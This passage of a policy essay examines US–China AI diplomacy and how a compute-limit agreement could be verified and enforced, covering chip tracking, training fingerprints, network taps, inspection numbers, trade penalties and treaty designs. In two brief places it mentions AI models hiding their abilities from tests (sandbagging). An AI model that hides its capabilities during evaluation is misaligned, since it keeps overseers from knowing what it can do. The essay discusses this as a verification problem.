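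An example with invented numbers shows why an incomplete channel could be dangerous. American officials find the agent in the power company's computers and think there is a 30% chance it is a deliberate attack. They believe China would warn them of 80% of accidents, and would send a false warning to disguise 20% of attacks. A warning would therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 10%, but silence would raise it to 63%.

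Now suppose that Chinese companies report only half of their accidents to their government, so that China can warn of only 40%. If China then gave no warning of an incident, the correct estimate would be 36%. American officials who did not know about the underreporting would still estimate 63%, and might retaliate against a government that had not heard of the incident. Each country therefore needs to know what share of accidents the other's companies report, as well as whom to call.

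### Research that rivals can share

The exchange on testing that Bessent described would go beyond emergencies. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, likewise suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But safety research can help a rival build better models. For instance, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful products.

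*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines which kinds of research rivals could work on together with the least risk of advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by tampering with shared software. It concludes that methods of verifying what AI developers do and shared protocols for work such as testing may be suitable areas for cooperation.

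American and Chinese experts could compare how often they test a model during training, how they check that it is not hiding its abilities, and who has to approve its release. They could keep secret the questions they use to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, along with the model's answers. A country that describes its testing procedures also reveals which dangers it has overlooked, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of a rival catching a dangerous model before release, especially if the rival's companies let anyone download their models.

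Cooperation on research would not slow either country down. This makes it easier to accept but also limits what it can achieve, because a government that learns a better test can still ignore the result.

### Chip controls as obstacle and leverage

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes an interim rule that increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The rule targets overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. The Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council, so Bessent, who heads the Treasury and was in charge of the AI dialogue, was also partly responsible for the new restrictions.

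China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides found no solution (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Yet on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. The extension avoided a confrontation before Miami, but it lasts only until 27 January 2027, shortly after the trade truce expires, and China can then restore the ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told VOA that general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remained in force.

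Critics argue that chip controls destroy the trust that safety talks need. China's complaint about the controls in Geneva is evidence that they cause friction, and a Chinese official may reasonably wonder whether American concern about AI risk is another reason to hold China back. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing advised in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The governments have only partly separated the two subjects, because the AI dialogue is part of their trade consultations and is led by the same officials. This arrangement gives the dialogue the attention of powerful officials, but the dialogue could end if the trade truce collapses.

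The September agreement had already shown that talks are possible under American restrictions, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rule. Supporters of controls believe that the controls lead China to negotiate, but these events do not show that, since China had also taken part in Geneva and wants a say in governing AI for its own reasons.

Export controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. It now licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip below the company's best, but China is not publicly known to have accepted any safety measure in exchange. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up their country's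 self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, the United States will have less to offer in a few years than it has now.

China's restrictions on minerals may be a better example of successful leverage. China broadened its controls on rare earths in October 2025, agreed on a trade truce with Trump later that month, and then suspended many of the controls. Tariffs and other threats also played a part, so it is unclear how much the mineral controls contributed. But China had specific controls that it was willing to lift. The United States could similarly offer access to particular chips in return for particular safety measures. Those chips would also help China train more powerful models, so the safety measures would have to be worth that risk.

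So far, chip controls have not stopped the talks, and China is not known to have made any concession on safety because of them. The stronger argument for the controls is that they limit China's compute, which can preserve an American lead whether or not the two governments are talking.

### What the talks achieved without a binding text

The American and Chinese governments started talking about AI without a treaty. Their dialogue is led by the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier, a real change from the Geneva meeting of lower-ranking officials. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, though he still expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Neither government has publicly accepted any limit on training or releasing frontier models, and nothing they have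 announced would have stopped any of the AI incidents of 2026.

The nuclear statement is the most solid result, because both governments made the same specific promise, but it probably changed their plans the least. The incident channel could change more, since a warning would give officials information they might otherwise lack, but it has achieved little if the two governments have only announced it.

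The AI channel between the United States and China lacks the practical detail of the hotline agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963. That agreement specified the cable's route, the equipment at each end and a backup radio link, and the line opened about ten weeks later. The agreement was binding, but its detail probably mattered more than its legal force, because each side already had a strong interest in preventing an accidental war. The same interest could support an AI channel without a treaty. In Miami, Trump and Xi could name the two offices responsible and publish a short list of incidents that require a warning. Neither step would need ratification or reveal how any model works, so continued silence about them would suggest that the channel is not a priority.

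## Whether an AI agreement could be verified and enforced

The United States and China can exchange warnings without inspecting each other's data centres, but if they agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. How hard that would be to prove depends on the rule. For example, a rule could require any developer that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model to tell the other parties in advance and to test the model for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

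### The hardware needed to reach the threshold

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Suppose it uses 40% of that capacity for useful work, because chips often have to wait for data.

1. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs 10^15 × 86,400 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^19, useful operations a day.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days.
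3. Dividing the chip-days by the number of chips gives the length of the training run.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost about $300 million, not counting the building and the electricity. A project of that size is hard to hide, which is why most verification plans start with chips.

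Much of this work goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who proposed that chips keep a record of their own activity, developers keep a record of each training run, and governments track who owns the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four things that inspectors would have to establish:

- The developer really ran the computations it declared.
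- Those computations obeyed the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the weakest of the four. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 30%.

The tools for each step are at different stages of development:

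| Step | Possible now | Prototype | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, reporting rules, serial numbers | – | Tracking chips from factory to destruction |
| Locating data centres | Satellite images, power and supplier records, intelligence | – | International inspections of suspected sites |
| Declaring workloads | Confidential reports to a national regulator | – | Reports that rival governments can check |
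| Checking declarations | Private tests of commercial models | Devices that limit traffic between chips | Chips that log training, large-scale network monitoring, a neutral data centre |
| Inspecting sites | Visits, cameras, counting chips | – | Reading records of past training from chips |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Anonymous reports, rewards | – | Regular private meetings with foreign inspectors |

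"Possible now" means that the tools exist, not that rival governments have agreed to use them.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors then check the location and owner of a random sample throughout the chips' lives.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for these older chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data and intelligence. Some chips would probably remain missing, but under the example rule a government could tolerate a few thousand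 missing H100s, since 1,000 would need almost eight years to reach the threshold.

Satellites can help find large data centres, including by detecting the heat they give off. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined government could disguise a site. Disguising it would cost more and involve more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. National intelligence agencies would also look for hidden sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from these agencies.

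These methods show where computing power is but not what it is used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that intelligence gathering alone cannot reliably reveal all the computations in a rival's data centres, so verification requires the rival's cooperation.

### Checking what the chips did

Under the example rule, a developer would declare which chips it used for each training run, how long it used them, and the total number of operations. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with the chip time available. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 4.5 million chip-days available in 90 days, and the declared work should account for nearly all of them.

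Power meters could show roughly how busy the chips were. If the measurements were off by 5%, the operator could hide 225,000 chip-days, enough for about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold in the example rule, but about twice the estimated compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, according to figures in Scher and colleagues. Meters with this error could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a high limit, but not one near the compute used for R1.

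Shavit proposes a more exact check:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the AI model in its memory and computes a short digital fingerprint of the copy. It is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the fingerprints.
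4. The developer produces the training record that matches each fingerprint, and the inspectors test whether that record is genuine, for example by repeating small parts of the training.

Under Shavit's method, a developer who trained a forbidden model would have to explain the fingerprints that the training left behind. But Shavit presented the method as a set of problems that engineers still have to solve. It needs special software on the chips, and researchers have yet to find reliable ways to detect a forged training record.

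Developers will not hand their models and data to a foreign inspector, so much recent work is on ways to test data without revealing it. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent Nvidia chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit organisation OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data. Harack believes the method could be used at scale today for commercial models. However, the participants were willing partners, and he warns against relying on current versions if a power such as the United States or China tried hard to break them.

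Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices may therefore be more practical. Network taps, for example, would record samples of the data passing between chips, and both governments could examine the design of the taps. Several groups worked on such devices in 2026:

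- *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on slowing the connections between small groups of chips. Training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions, so a limit can block the first and allow the second. The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype of such a limiter.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of a data centre through the monitored cables. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
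- *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how taps, software and a secure place for analysis could fit together without any chip that both sides have to trust.

These are components and designs, and nobody has shown that they would withstand a government's attempts to defeat them in a working data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, leaves open whether manufacturers could make enough taps with sufficient capacity, and calls for pilot projects.

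Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install separate devices within several months, while new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. Their pessimistic assumptions about the technology make the forecast more credible. But the forecast also assumes political will, and in April 2026 Harack was still urging governments to begin serious work.

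### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors could detect a secret run by checking a random sample of a company's chips, provided each chip that took part kept a record of it. If a tenth of the chips took part, 22 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If a hundredth took part, inspectors would need 230 checks for the same chance.

Shavit's fuller calculation allows for chips that happened to save no fingerprint. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within 30 days, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 a year among 10 million chips worldwide. Detecting runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million faster chips would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.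 The number grows with the stock of chips, so 50 million chips would take about 1,160 inspectors.

This cost estimate is reassuring, but the inspectors would depend on the fingerprinting software. Without it, they could count chips and look for tampering but could not determine what the chips had done months earlier.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly, and offering rewards and anonymity to those who report violations. Many people work on a frontier model; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 employees, the chance would be 18%.

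Employees don't decide independently whether to report violations, though, because a government can frighten all of them into silence at once, as the Soviet Union did for years in its biological weapons programme. Whistleblowers would probably be more useful against companies in open societies than against a police state. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over more of the work.

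### Better algorithms and scattered training

A limit on compute is meant to limit what models can do, but the compute needed for a given ability changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve it every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to reach an ability that once took 10^26. Training on 10,000 H100s would take 36 days instead of 289, and the developer would not have to notify anyone.

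DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of its time, but the rule would not have covered it, because its estimated 4 × 10^24 operations were only 4% of the example threshold. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many smaller data centres. For 10 million chips, Shavit's figures give 6,000 checks a year for runs of about 10^26 operations and 77,000 for runs of about 10^25.

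Developers can also spread training over several sites, so the example rule should count all the operations in a run, wherever the chips are. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will become almost as efficient as training in one place, which would force governments to monitor small data centres too. Satellites would then be less useful, but tracking individual chips would still work.

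Some dangers involve hardly any compute. A developer can adapt an existing model with little of it, and people can copy a finished model without leaving a trace that chip inspectors could find. Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can permanently prevent AI from gaining a particular ability. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.

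*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that an inspector can measure nuclear material without being as capable as the people who made it, whereas judging an AI model's abilities may require comparable capability. A model that recognised a test might also hide what it can do. Inspectors may therefore be able to prove that a developer ran the required tests, but not that the tests found any dangerous abilities the model has.

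### Penalties and incentives

Inspectors will sometimes find discrepancies that could be either mistakes or violations. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for an explanation, then closer inspections, then a temporary shutdown of the data centre or partial penalties. This would reduce the risk that a faulty power meter ends the agreement.

If a violation is clear, the other parties can stop keeping the rule themselves. That threat, which made restraint possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, needs no court or international police. But the punishment brings back the race that everyone wanted to avoid, and it may come too late. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 29 days, so a check that finds violations within 30 days might find a finished model. To gain time, inspectors could look for runs at a fraction of the threshold.

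Governments could also withhold chips. Some designs would build enforcement into the chips, which would slow down unless they regularly received a digital licence. But chip makers have not solved the security problems, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers. Ordinary export controls are simpler and already exist, but they work better against countries that import chips than against the United States, where Nvidia is based. China's controls on minerals are one of the few comparable threats against the United States.

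Penalties would probably be worth the effort. In Hoffman and colleagues' review of treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature associated with better results. Environmental policy also offers an encouraging precedent for enforcement through trade.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept its CFC industry and perhaps attracted factories from countries that joined. To prevent this, members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted products that contained CFCs. Non-members that could show they followed the rules could keep trading.

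The treaty combined its penalties with help for developing countries, which got more time to comply and, from the early 1990s, had many of their costs paid by a fund. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has now phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade measures, because chemical companies were also developing substitutes.

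An AI agreement could copy this combination. Members could sell advanced chips and cloud computing only to countries that accept the rule, and offer poorer members cheap access to tested models. Countries would then have a reason to join even if they cared little about catastrophic risk.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify and enforce than the ban on CFCs. Companies could replace CFCs at a modest cost, but a government that gives up a more powerful AI model may have no substitute for it. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, where scientists can measure them, while a secret training run leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

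The third difference concerns what a trade ban can cover. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics, and decided that this was not feasible. A car designed with the help of a forbidden AI model would pose the same difficulty, since a customs officer could not tell from examining it that the model had been used. Trade measures on chips and access to models are therefore more realistic than a ban on everything made with the help of AI.

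### Three designs for an institution

Proposals differ in whom they would check and what would happen to a violator.

| | Body modelled on the IAEA | Certification tied to trade | Draft halt by MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it checks | Data centres and developers | Governments' own regulation | Data centres, chip supply and research |
| What happens to large training runs | Inspectors check them against agreed rules | National regulators oversee them under common standards | Banned above 10^24 operations |
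| Main penalty | Report to political bodies | Loss of trade | Sanctions, and disruption of projects if needed |
| Need for new technology | High | Lower at first | High |

The IAEA is the most common model for verifying an AI agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported creating a similar agency for AI, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips to nuclear material because both have civilian and military uses, need large investments, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI.

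The International Atomic Energy Agency's record on enforcement is less encouraging. Its inspectors report serious violations, but the UN Security Council decides how to respond. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that in Iran's case the consequences took decades. An AI agency that reported to the Security Council would be even weaker, because the United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves. Most nuclear inspections also take place in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspections would have to begin with the two strongest powers.

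*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's laws and regulators met common standards. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the organization with the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering standards.

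Certification would let each country keep control of its own inspectors, which makes it easier to accept. But it would depend on each government's honesty, because a government that wanted its companies to break the rule could have excellent laws and tell its regulator not to enforce them. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not stop a military race. Trade penalties might persuade smaller countries to join, but few governments could afford to stop buying American or Chinese goods that AI had helped to make.

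The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wants to stop progress towards it, potentially for decades. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The limit has to be this low because, on the assumptions used above, 16 of these chips could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years.

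The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, to stop better algorithms from undermining the compute limit. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible methods and concedes that such work could help governments abuse verification or help violators evade it. Research would be the hardest part to police, because a few people can develop an idea without a large data centre.

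Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that nearly every country must take part. They admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

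Whether a treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Even someone who accepts the danger needs further arguments for a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scher and colleagues take as their starting point. It finds that the book argues for the danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now.

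The halt is more than governments need for the example rule, and certification alone is probably too little. A small inspectorate run jointly by the United States and China, with trade benefits for other countries that joined, would fit the rule better than any of the three designs, though it would still need the tools that engineers have not finished.

### Objections and replies

Companies and armies fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. Khrushchev limited nuclear inspections partly because he thought inspectors would be spies. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer would bring its training data there, a digital fingerprint would prove that it had used the same data in training, and an agreed program would report only whether the training followed the rule. Inspectors could also keep their test questions secret, which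 matters if the questions concern biological weapons. This is a good solution for commercial models if somebody can build such a centre. Armies are likely to remain suspicious, and if they kept their data centres out of the agreement, a government could move forbidden training there.

The objection about sovereignty is easier to answer when the parties consent. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons directly, without handing authority to an international agency, and Washington and Beijing could do the same with data centres. This would fit Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" better than a UN inspectorate would. The objection still applies to countries that refuse to join. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* quotes a draft treaty that would oblige its parties to assist, or at least not impede,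 "reasonable measures" against the development of superintelligence in such countries. If one of those measures were an attack, much would depend on how "reasonable" was interpreted.

An agreement could also concentrate power. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would govern everyone else's access to large-scale computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that developing countries might get verification equipment that they "can use but cannot govern", and that the AI industry might capture the institution. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting inspections to very large collections of chips and requiring several parties to approve any penalty. They also describe licensing systems that would let inspectors see who was using the chips but not switch them off. These measures would reduce the danger of abuse, but Kenya or Brazil would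 still have little influence over a two-member council. Scher and colleagues allow other powerful states to join the council later, which would help Britain or France more than countries without frontier developers.

Diplomacy may be too slow. The nuclear test talks took five years to produce a limited treaty, and in five years AI developers could make any threshold in today's drafts obsolete. Governments can shorten the delay by letting a technical body adjust the threshold and by preparing before they agree on a rule. A registry of new chips, protection for whistleblowers and pilots of network taps would help national regulators even if negotiations failed. Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that rivals can move quickly after a shock. If an AI disaster had the same effect, leaders could agree on a limit within days, but they could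 not build and install millions of monitoring devices in that time.
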